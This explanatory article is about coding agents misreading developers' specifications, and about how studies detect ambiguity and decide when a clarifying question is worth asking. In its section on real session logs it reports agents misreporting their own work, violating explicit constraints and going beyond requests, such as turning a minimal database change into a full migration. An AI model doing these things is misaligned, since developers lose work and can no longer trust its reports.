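# Detecting When Coding Agents Misread Task Specifications

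## What it means for a coding agent to misread a task

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Developers mostly use such agents through products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where they type a request in ordinary language and get back a changed program. The agent misreads the task when it acts on an interpretation that differs from what the developer wanted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asked for pagination, meaning explicit navigation from page to page, and the agent built infinite scrolling, which can work correctly without being what the developer asked for.

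### How a request reaches the model

The software around the model, which supplies its tools, files and instructions, goes by the name of harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the Codex harness works through a task:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file.
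3. If the model requested a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool.

That closing message can report finished work or ask a question. The loop doesn't require the model to ask when the request leaves something out, so the model can guess and carry on. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes nearly the same cycle, in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies results. It also mentions a tool for asking the user questions.

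Text enters the prompt by different routes. Each message in the initial Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The user's request and standing instructions arrive in the user role, while the contents of a source file arrive as tool output. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md sit in the project like any other file but contain standing rules, and Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md to the conversation automatically. The sentence "amounts are in cents" may therefore reach the model as a standing rule, as one line in a file's printed contents, or not at all if it is in a file the model doesn't open. It may also disappear later, because Claude Code condenses long conversations into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost when this happens.

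### Specification and intent

The specification is everything the agent receives about what to build: the request, the issue text, any examples and written rules. Intent is the behaviour the developer wants, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) define R as the requirement (what people want), S as the written specification, W as the assumptions about the environment and P as the program. Development succeeds when S and W together entail R, and P satisfies S. But the agent builds from its own interpretation of S, which they write Ŝ. Development can therefore fail because S does not capture R or because Ŝ departs from S. For example, a developer who types "A² + B" while wanting (A + B)² will get the wrong program from an agent that follows the text literally. This section still counts that as a misreading, although the agent is hardly to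 blame.

Specifications invite misreadings in three ways.

A specification is ambiguous when it allows two or more readings that lead to different behaviour. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that receives two positive integers A and B and must "output the square of A + B". This could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 25 and 7 when A = 2 and B = 3.

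*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a requirement as ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and the expected outputs differ for some input x (F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x)). Differences in phrasing that don't change the implementation don't count. In the example, the two formulas agree only when 2A + B = 1, which is impossible for positive integers, so a single sample output would show which formula is intended. A sample is not always enough. Asked to remove duplicate occurrences from [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one program keeps the first copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], while another drops every repeated number and returns [1, 3, 5]. Both programs give the same answer on a list without repeats, so a sample using such a list would not show which interpretation is intended.

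A task is underspecified when it leaves out information needed for the intended result. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at missing information that would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a database query must count "quick pit stops", but no text defines how fast a quick stop is.

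A specification is contradictory when no program can meet all of its requirements. Another query from Trinh and colleagues requests statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

Researchers don't agree on where ambiguity ends and underspecification begins. Yang and colleagues treat omitted detail as one type of ambiguity, which they call vagueness. Their example is a function that returns "the product of the digits". For 3526, the answer is 180 if the program multiplies every digit and 15 if it multiplies only the odd ones. Few people would guess the second reading from the wording alone. The distinction matters for detection because a careful reader can often see both meanings of an ambiguous sentence, but may find nothing in the text to show that a fact is missing.

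### Misreadings, coding errors and broken rules

A wrong result doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the developer wants a program that computes (A + B)², and enters 2 for A and 3 for B. If the agent takes the request to mean A² + B and codes that correctly, the program prints 7, and the error is a misreading. If the agent understands the request but writes `A + B ** 2` in Python, the program prints 11 because Python applies the power before the addition, and the error is in the code. If the developer also wrote "use no external libraries" and the agent imported one anyway, the program prints the correct answer, 25, but the agent has broken a clear rule.

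The remedies differ too. Asking the user a question could have prevented the misreading, and an ordinary test would have caught the slip in the code. Asking would not have stopped the agent from breaking the rule, since it already had the answer.

Tang and colleagues label misread intent separately from violated constraints in real coding sessions, and they found misread intent in about 27% of the episodes in which a developer pushed back. In one example of a violated constraint, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Another label covers wrong diagnoses of the project, such as treating a build failure in one particular file as a cache problem. An agent that makes this kind of mistake may still have understood the developer perfectly. An episode can have several labels, and the boundaries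 between them are not sharp. Two human annotators chose identical sets of these labels for 79% of a sample of 100 records.

Misreading a specification is also different from being misled by a flawed one. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests from a specification, has separate verdicts for tests that fail because the agent misread a sentence, because it made an unsupported assumption where the specification was missing or ambiguous, and because the specification was misleading. Its guidelines recommend rewriting the specification only for gaps and misleading text. Checking the task text can't reveal that an agent will misread a clear sentence, because the text has no flaw to find.

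### Why passing tests can hide a misreading

Agents check their work largely by running tests, short programs that compare actual output with expected output. An agent that reads the square request as A² + B will write a test that expects 7 for the inputs 2 and 3. Its code also returns 7, so the test passes. In the notation of Sion and April, code and tests that both come from Ŝ can agree with each other and still disagree with S. This is more an argument than a finding, because in their own experiment the agent's programs were correct and its tests fell short because they were incomplete.

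Other measurements point the same way, though less directly. Benchmarks usually grade an agent with hidden tests that it never sees. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents build features in successive stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, against 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests barely predicted a pass on the hidden ones. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in most failures of its test-first method, the code satisfied the generated tests but failed the hidden ones. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that agents treat passing their own tests as proof that the work is finished, even when the tests have missed an error. None of these figures isolates misreadings, because they also include forgotten edge cases and plain bugs.

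In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve short programming tasks and kept solutions with faults that were fairly hard to expose. They then compared tests that the models wrote before any code existed with tests that they wrote after the faulty code. The earlier tests caught 25% of the faults and the later ones about 14%, so seeing wrong code does seem to make models write tests that agree with it. Even the tests written from the task description alone missed three in four faults, partly because the study selected hard ones. A model that misreads a sentence once may well also misread it the same way again.

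Hidden tests are also limited, because they fix one reading and pass any agent that chooses it, for whatever reason. If both readings of the square request seem equally likely, an agent that picks at random passes half the time. Trinh and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as a question that resolved the ambiguity.

### What names, comments and documentation can tell an agent

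Where the request leaves something open, the text in and around the code may close it. Three kinds of text matter most for this.

Identifiers are the names that programmers choose for variables, functions, classes and files. A function called `square_of_sum` would make the A + B request unambiguous. Yang and colleagues give a subtler example, a function described as returning the strings that "contain given pattern". Read literally, the pattern `a*` matches none of "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b". Read as a regular expression, a small language for describing text, it matches at least the first three. But the function is called `filter_by_substring` and its second input is called `substring`, and both names suggest the literal reading. An agent can hardly overlook a function's name, since any code that uses the function must repeat it. But a name has little room for conditions or exceptions, and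 the program can still run if the function's behaviour changes and its name doesn't.

Comments are notes in the code that the computer skips. They sit beside the lines they explain and can hold details that don't fit in a name, such as the order of two steps or the reason for an odd exception. An outdated comment doesn't cause an error.

Documentation includes README files, instruction files and docstrings (descriptions attached to individual functions). Developers can use it to record units, project-wide conventions and worked examples ("2 and 3 give 25"). But much of it is separate from the code, so the agent has to find it and the developer has to remember to update it.

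All of this is evidence of what some programmer meant when they wrote it. This evidence is weakest when the developer now wants to change the behaviour that the old names and notes describe.

How often the surrounding project supplies a missing detail depends on the detail. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined 200 agent-written tests that fell short where a requirement left information unstated. In 120 of them, the information was in the agent's own workspace, in places such as prepared test data or helper code. In most of the other 80, it appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish between the location of the files to change, which an agent can work out from the code, and information about the expected behaviour or the error. Asking for the location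 can still help: five of the six models they tested solved a larger share of issues when the user had provided it. If only the user knows the expected behaviour, an agent that doesn't ask has to guess it.

### How studies score detection

A detector, which may be a separate program or the agent itself, flags tasks that need a clarifying question. Its false positive rate is the share of clear tasks that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of unclear tasks that it misses. A detector can lower either rate simply by flagging more or less often, but doing so raises the other. Cuadron and Gupta saw both extremes when ten models reviewed finished code for mistakes. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

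For clarifying questions, precision is the share of the questions asked that were needed, and recall is the share of the needed questions that the agent asked. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low when either is low. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a task with five blockers, their term for planted problems that only the user can resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the five blockers has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its F1 is 14.5%, while the plain average of the two is 44%.

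Precision also depends on how common unclear tasks are. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are unclear, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will raise 80 correct flags and 180 false ones, a precision of about 31%. A benchmark with only unclear tasks can't measure false flags.

The usual score for finished code is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes the hidden tests. Some studies report pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes. An agent that guesses is more likely to succeed under pass@3. If it picks at random between two readings in each of three independent attempts, it has a 7 in 8 chance of picking the right one at least once.

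Most tests of clarifying questions use a simulated user, a program that has the full specification and answers the agent. The simulated user's design affects the scores. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use a language model that answers from the complete issue text and reports when a detail isn't there. Fang and colleagues compare each question with a list of questions that their annotators marked as necessary. If nothing on the list matches, the simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity on that point. A sensible question that the annotators didn't foresee therefore counts as a miss, and the reply misleads the agent.

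## When a misreading can be detected in principle

An agent given an ambiguous request settles on one reading, whether or not it notices the others. Several research groups have described this choice mathematically, and their work shows which misreadings can be detected before the developer sees the result.

### Readings and probabilities

A reading here means a set of programs that all behave the same way, even if their code differs. A request for "the square of A + B" has two readings, (A + B)² and A² + B. The agent in effect assigns a probability to each. We can only estimate these probabilities, by running the agent many times on the same request. If it implements (A + B)² in 19 of 20 runs, its probability for that reading is about 95%.

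*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) uses H for the set of solutions that meet the stated requirements and H* for the set that the user would accept. It defines a task as ambiguous when H contains all of H* and at least one other solution. An agent can't apply this definition directly, because only the user knows H*. The agent can list members of H and check whether they behave differently, but a difference in behavior doesn't show that the task is ambiguous. For example, if a function must return the distinct words in a file and the developer doesn't care about their order, programs that sort the words and programs that don't are different readings, but neither is a misreading.

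### Uncertainty about the reading and about the code

If five runs on the same request produce programs that behave differently, the model may have interpreted the request differently across runs, or it may have interpreted it the same way each time and made different coding mistakes. Only the first case calls for asking the user a question.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two with an equation:

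H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

X is the request, Y is the model's output, and C is a clarification, a sentence added to the request that limits it to one reading. H is entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 bits if the output is always the same and 1 bit if two outputs are equally likely. The first term on the right measures how much the output depends on the clarification, and so reflects ambiguity. The second is the average spread that remains once the request is clarified.

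Suppose the model implements each reading of the square request half the time, and implements the reading correctly whenever a clarification fixes it. The total is 1 bit, all of it in the first term. If the model instead faces a clear but difficult task, and writes the right program half the time and a program with one particular bug the other half, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is in the second term. A detector that only counts disagreements would treat the two cases alike.

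To estimate the terms, Hou and colleagues had GPT-4 write possible clarifications and GPT-3.5 answer the question with each one added. They tested this on trivia questions, not code. An ambiguous question got a higher ambiguity score than a clear one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 55% for scoring by the plain spread of the answers. The figure rose to 90% when the dataset's annotators supplied the clarifications, so much of the shortfall seems to come from readings that GPT-4's clarifications didn't cover.

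Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, argue that clarification improves the result when the request is ambiguous and the model can use the reply. Asking doesn't help if the model would fail at the task anyway. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then generate ten answers that a user might give. It groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. For "There, on the trunk", which the model had to translate into French, 60% of the simulated answers meant the back of a car and 40% meant a storage chest, giving an entropy of 0.97 bits.

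INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but it scored only between 50% (chance) and 63% at picking out the inputs that would benefit from clarification. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Why agreement between samples is weak evidence

All these methods depend on the model's outputs varying. Suppose there are two readings, the model picks the first with probability p on each run, its code is flawless, and the test inputs tell the readings apart. Then n independent samples all follow the first reading with probability pⁿ and all follow the second with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

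| Model's probability for the reading it favours | 5 samples agree | 10 samples agree | 50 samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

The formula doesn't take the developer's intent into account. If the developer wants (A + B)² and the model chooses A² + B 95% of the time, five samples will all agree in 77% of cases, and the misreading will go undetected. Extra samples make disagreement more likely, but if the model chooses the wrong reading 99% of the time, even fifty samples will usually agree. Extra samples don't help at all if the model always chooses the same wrong reading.

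Disagreement is stronger evidence, because if two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* to prove that the probability of two sampled programs disagreeing on an input is at most twice the probability of one program being wrong on it. But a low disagreement rate does not imply a low error rate. In the example with p = 0.95, two samples disagree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, whether the model's most common reading is right (a 5% error rate) or wrong (a 95% error rate).

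Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks. Comparing ten programs per task detected about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors of any kind, including misreadings. Comparing fifty raised that share by 8 percentage points. They report no false alarms, which follows from their assumption that each task has exactly one correct behaviour. The assumption fails for the list of distinct words, where two programs can behave differently and both satisfy the developer. The detectors in ClarifyGPT and CONTRA, both covered later, also compare candidate programs.

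Comparing several models may catch a misreading that one model misses. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures disagreement across models when building training data for clarification. This helps if the models tend toward different interpretations, but much less if they have learned the same default from similar text. The researchers also note that some queries get consistent answers while still lacking essential information, so they add a second check, in which a model reads the query and judges whether anything is missing.

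Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that training on human preferences pulls a model towards what the average user wants, so it may do worst for a user who wants something unusual. They choose questions as if all compatible solutions were equally likely, and in a guessing game this worked much better than using the model's own probabilities. Equal weighting is reasonable for choosing a question but poor for deciding whether to ask one. As Zhang and Choi point out, "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia, and an assistant that considered it as likely as Boston, Massachusetts would ask all the time.

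*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models are confidently wrong about a task. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to model an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. Here the hidden part is the user's task. A simulated user opens with a vague request, and the model can keep talking or commit to starting work. After each turn, the model ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct, in a separate conversation that doesn't affect the main one.

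On tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involve writing code and running commands, 14 models ranked the right task first 32% of the time on average when they committed, with a range from 7%, the rate expected from guessing, to 61%. For some models, Dai and colleagues also recorded how confident the ranking was, where "confident" merely means less uncertain than the median episode. The largest Qwen3.5 model was confident and right in 27% of episodes and confident and wrong in 18%, so about 40% of its confident choices were wrong. The smallest Qwen3.5 model was confident and wrong in only 5%, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give more warning. The opening requests were deliberately abstract, and the models ran with little or no reasoning, so these rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary coding requests.

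Training can change a model's confidence. Dai and colleagues trained the small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on a shopping version of the test, rewarding it for ranking the right product high in few turns. Its share of confident errors fell from 53% to 19%, while its share of correct choices rose only from 15% to 24%. Most of the drop came from confident errors becoming uncertain ones, which a detector has some chance of catching.

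### When the specification is clear but wrong

Comparing samples can't detect the mismatch when the specification is clear but differs from what the developer meant. If the developer types "A² + B" but wants (A + B)², every competent sample computes A² + B. In the notation of Kobalczyk and colleagues, H (the programs that meet the stated requirements) and H* (the programs the user would accept) don't overlap. Their definition of ambiguity excludes this case because it assumes that every program in H* is also in H. Narrowing H can't help, because it doesn't contain the program the developer wants.

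A question could still catch the mistake. In their coding experiments, Kobalczyk and colleagues let the agent propose a test case for confirmation, and a developer who saw "2 and 3 give 7" would probably object. But their method scores a question by how evenly the candidate programs divide among the possible answers. All the candidates return 7, so this question scores zero and the agent never asks it. An agent can catch such errors only by showing its reading to the developer even when all its candidate programs agree, or by finding evidence outside the request, such as a function called `square_of_sum`.

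### When a question is worth asking

Even a well-founded doubt doesn't always justify an interruption. Let r be the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, L the time lost to rework if it is, and c the time lost to asking and answering the question. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves r × L on average, so it is worthwhile when r × L > c.

If a question takes 3 minutes and a misreading causes 60 minutes of rework, asking at a 20% risk of misreading saves 12 minutes of rework on average. At a 3% risk it saves 1.8 minutes, less than the question takes, so the agent should proceed without asking. The break-even risk is the question time divided by the rework time, c / L, which is 5% here. If the rework took only 10 minutes, the break-even risk would be 30%.

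Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general form of this rule. The agent compares the expected value of its best action now with the expected value of its best action after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks if it exceeds the penalty for asking. Because the break-even risk depends on the stakes, a fixed rule such as "ask below 90% confidence" can't suit every task. In a guessing game that Dong and colleagues ran, the best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% when the penalty for each question rose tenfold. Their rule needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but at the highest penalty it did worse than never asking.

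A question can yield information without being worth asking. Asking whether to sort the distinct words might resolve a full bit of uncertainty but be worth nothing to a developer who doesn't care about the order. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared choosing questions by value with choosing them by information gain, using ambiguous trivia questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, choosing by information gain gave similar accuracy but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. They also count what the agent learns by acting. If a developer can glance at a finished button and say "blue, not green", building it first may be better than asking. L in the formula is small in that case, but large when the developer doesn't notice the error for weeks.

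The formula so far assumes the user knows the answer. If only half of the replies settle the matter, asking at a 20% risk of misreading saves 6 minutes instead of 12, and the break-even risk doubles to 10%. If only one reply in four does, asking saves 3 minutes, which is as long as the question takes, so there is no longer any reason to ask. Wrong replies are worse than empty ones. If 15% of replies are wrong and the agent follows them all, asking cuts the risk only from 20% to 15%, which also saves just 3 minutes.

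Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measured the effect of such users, though in trivia questions and product search rather than code. Their score gives 1 point for identifying the user's intent and subtracts points for the conversation itself and for useless questions. Regret is the gap between a model's score and that of a reference planner that knows the possible intents. When simulated users became contradictory, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 turns per conversation to 2.3. It identified the intent slightly less often (67% of the time, down from 71%), and its score was about the same as if it had answered immediately. Models with similar accuracy can also score very differently. With cooperative users, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the intent about 79% of the time, but Scout took nearly twice as many turns and scored 0.44, compared with 0.66 for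 GPT-4.1.

The agent also needs a good question to ask. Dai and colleagues put 50 people in the assistant's place in a shopping test. The people picked the right product 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model. The models' median accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they used the people's conversations instead of their own, which shows that they could use the information well enough but hadn't asked for it.

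The weakest part of the calculation is r, because the agent has to estimate it. If the true risk is 20% but the agent puts it at 3%, the agent follows the rule correctly by not asking, and the developer loses 9 minutes on average. *CLEAT* (2026) avoids relying on the agent's estimate during training. From the same point in a conversation, it samples continuations in which the agent asks and others in which it proceeds, and scores both against the user's actual goal. This requires a training environment that contains the goal, which an agent working for a real developer doesn't have.

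## What records of real coding sessions show

The examples above used invented numbers for the risk of a misreading. Records of real sessions come closest to measuring that risk, although they mostly show misreadings that a developer noticed and complained about. Tools such as SpecStory and Entire.io save a developer's conversations with a coding agent alongside the project's code, and some developers publish both on GitHub, where researchers can collect them.

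### From chat logs to episodes

Tang and colleagues collected 14,789 sessions that developers had saved with SpecStory and added 5,785 from the dataset presented in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). That dataset continues to grow with logs from Entire.io. The combined 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 search each session for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. The model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside a request in the third. It had to quote the messages that supported each episode.

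This first pass produced 29,896 episodes, many of them wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 flagged an agent's action that the developer hadn't objected to. More often, it relied on events that weren't in the log. For example, it marked a task as skipped when the agent might have done it in a tool call that SpecStory didn't save. A second pass by the same model rejected 46% of the episodes and kept 16,118.

Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Two annotators also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the search 1.77 out of 2 on average, where 2 means it missed nothing.

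GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode and why. In a sample of 100 episodes, its labels matched the researchers' final labels 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% of the time for the cause. The two researchers had agreed on the cause only 65% of the time before they discussed their differences. A chat log often doesn't contain enough information to determine why an agent did something.

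### What developers complained about

Roughly 4,300 of the episodes involve misread intent. The six most common labels are below, with separate figures for agents that run inside a code editor, such as Cursor, and agents that run on the command line, such as Claude Code. Because an episode can have several labels, the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
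|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 attributed 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes to an underspecified request, a label that here also covers ambiguous and inconsistent requests. In one of these episodes, the pagination case, the developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent announced a plan that mentioned making the page scrollable. The plan hinted at the misreading, but the developer objected only after the agent had finished, asking how to get to the next page. Instead of questioning its interpretation, the agent replied that the page already had infinite scroll pagination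 and needed no manual navigation.

If the 44% is roughly right, a tool that looks for gaps in the request would have had nothing to find in more than half of the misreadings that developers complained about. The true figure may be lower than 44%, because GPT-5.4 chose the label after seeing the developer's correction, and a request looks more incomplete once the reader knows what was missing. It could also be higher, because the label for causes is the least reliable part of the study.

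Agents sometimes misread requests that seem clear. One developer asked why a slide was "showing landscape". The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's format to 4:3, which it called portrait. The developer wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. Tang and colleagues labelled this as both misread intent and going beyond the request. Of the episodes in which an agent went beyond the request, 39% have both labels. The two patterns they describe for such episodes are treating a question as an instruction and widening a narrow task.

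Violated constraints and wrong diagnoses usually have different causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and 41% of the wrong diagnoses to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information about the project. Reading more of the code first could prevent many of those wrong diagnoses.

In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) show a resolution in the conversation. In 91.49% of these the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99%, about 45 cases, the agent corrected itself. The study includes an episode only if the developer objects, so it usually leaves out misreadings that the agent notices and repairs first, and the 2.99% is therefore not the share of all mistakes that agents catch.

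### Editor and command line, and changes over time

Command-line sessions are longer than editor sessions, with a median of five user messages against three. They have fewer episodes per message (0.051 against 0.132), and a larger share of those episodes involve broken constraints. Underspecified requests account for 11% of command-line episodes and 18% of editor episodes, possibly because people write out a task more fully when they intend to leave the agent to work alone. But the two groups also use different agents for different work, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that the interface causes the difference. The same pattern appeared in weaker form when they compared editor and command-line sessions from SpecStory alone.

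Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The share of episodes involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses shrank, while the share involving violated constraints or misreported work grew. The share involving misread intent also fell overall, but showed no significant trend within either editor or command-line sessions. The decline therefore probably reflects the growing number of command-line sessions, where misread intent is less common. Misreadings seem to have become rarer at about the same pace as other problems, while agents got better at writing working code.

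### Requests that take shape turn by turn

Developers often work out their intent along the way, but all these figures treat it as something they have from the start. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort 74,998 messages from 11,579 editor sessions by what the developer was trying to do. The model's labels had an average F1 of 0.80 against labels that two researchers had agreed on. These sessions also come from SpecStory, so they probably overlap heavily with those above.

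Only 5.86% of the messages ask for something new, while 24.84% adjust code that already exists or is in progress. Another 7.21% are what the researchers call alignment corrections, in which the code runs but isn't what the user meant. This category, the closest to a misreading, makes up 0.73% of opening messages, which usually come before the agent has done anything to correct, and 8.40% of later ones.

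Many of the adjustments have nothing to do with misreading. A developer who writes "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" (a library for command-line programs) has probably changed their mind, and one who has added a field to the database needs the rest of the program to match. Asking questions at the start can't reveal a preference that the developer forms only after seeing the result. This limits what early detection can achieve, but it's impossible to tell from the logs by how much, because a developer who has changed their mind and one whose agent misunderstood may write the same message.

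Later messages also depend heavily on context. A third of all messages have 50 characters or fewer, and one reads in full, "Nope, still gray." A detector that examines only that message would flag it as underspecified, although an agent that has followed the conversation may understand it. Some developers tell the agent when to ask questions, with instructions such as "if you encounter an error, stop and ask me". About 6% of messages contain rules about how the agent should behave.

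### How often agents ask and users interrupt

By September 2026, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages. In its Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of prompts. (Tang and colleagues quote 41% for pushback, from an earlier release.)

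The 46% is far higher than the rate Tang and colleagues found, about one episode for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. Some of the difference comes from counting, since a developer may complain five times about one problem. The rest probably comes from definitions. Baumann and colleagues count reports that something doesn't work and changes of direction such as "actually, let's do X instead", which don't necessarily mean that the agent did anything wrong. So 46% isn't an estimate of how often agents misread their users.

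Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

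Baumann and colleagues note that their own figure for questions is much lower. The two studies cover different people, since SWE-chat includes only developers who publish their logs. They may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification stop is a call to Claude Code's question tool, and if they count only such calls, they miss questions the agent writes in an ordinary message.

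Only some stops are clarifying questions in the sense used here. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. In 35% of stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Most of the others were for test results, passwords or permission. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The rates therefore show that Claude asks more when tasks get harder, but not whether it asks about the points it would otherwise get wrong.

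Coding agents have many chances to misread what a user wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divided the decisions in about 400,000 sessions into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (how to do it). People made about 70% of the planning decisions, leaving roughly 30% to the agent. Users are happy to leave many of these to the agent, but any wrong guess about intent would also be among them.

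### Could pushback serve as a live detector?

Researchers already use developers' pushback to score completed sessions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page describes a measure in which a judge model reads each follow-up prompt and decides whether the developer accepted the agent's work. Tang and colleagues suggest running their method continuously on live sessions. A harness could similarly monitor live sessions and tell the agent to reconsider its interpretation whenever the user objects.

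The obvious weakness is that the agent has usually finished the work by then. Interruptions come earlier. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just after the agent had called the tool that closes Claude Code's planning mode, although that tool accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. At that point the agent has finished a plan but hasn't yet changed any code. Stopping there is easy, so the figure partly reflects the product's design. Still, it suggests that people catch mistakes when an agent shows them what it is about to do. Showing them is also the remedy for a specification that is clear but wrong.

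Developers also push back for reasons other than a misread request, so an agent that took every complaint as a sign of misreading would be right about a quarter of the time. Misread intent appears in 27% of the episodes in the larger study. In *Programming by Chat*, alignment corrections are 7.21% of messages and reports of failures are 24.00%, so corrections make up about 23% of the two combined. The studies' data overlap, so the second figure only weakly supports the first. A one-in-four chance may still be enough to justify a question, since the developer is already typing and answering takes little extra effort. In the earlier example, the break-even risk was 5%. When the developer asked how to reach the next page, the agent could have asked whether they wanted page buttons.

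To do this, the harness must first recognise the complaint. Baumann and colleagues tested models on 100 human-labelled messages. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model they chose for the full dataset, distinguished pushback from other messages with 79% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 reached 83%. Two people who independently labelled 90 messages agreed on 94% of them, so better models could probably close much of the gap.

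Defining what counts as a correction is a harder problem, particularly when a request is underspecified. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, instructs its judge model not to count a message that adds information the agent could not have had. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback when it redirects the agent by supplying missing context. If a developer says "the amounts are in cents" after the agent assumed dollars, the message might or might not be counted, even though this is the kind of misreading that a clarifying question would prevent. The question about the next page is another borderline case. The instructions for SWE-chat's classifier list asking a question as normal progress, whereas *SWE-WhatIf* counts a question as a correction if it expresses doubt about a choice the agent made.

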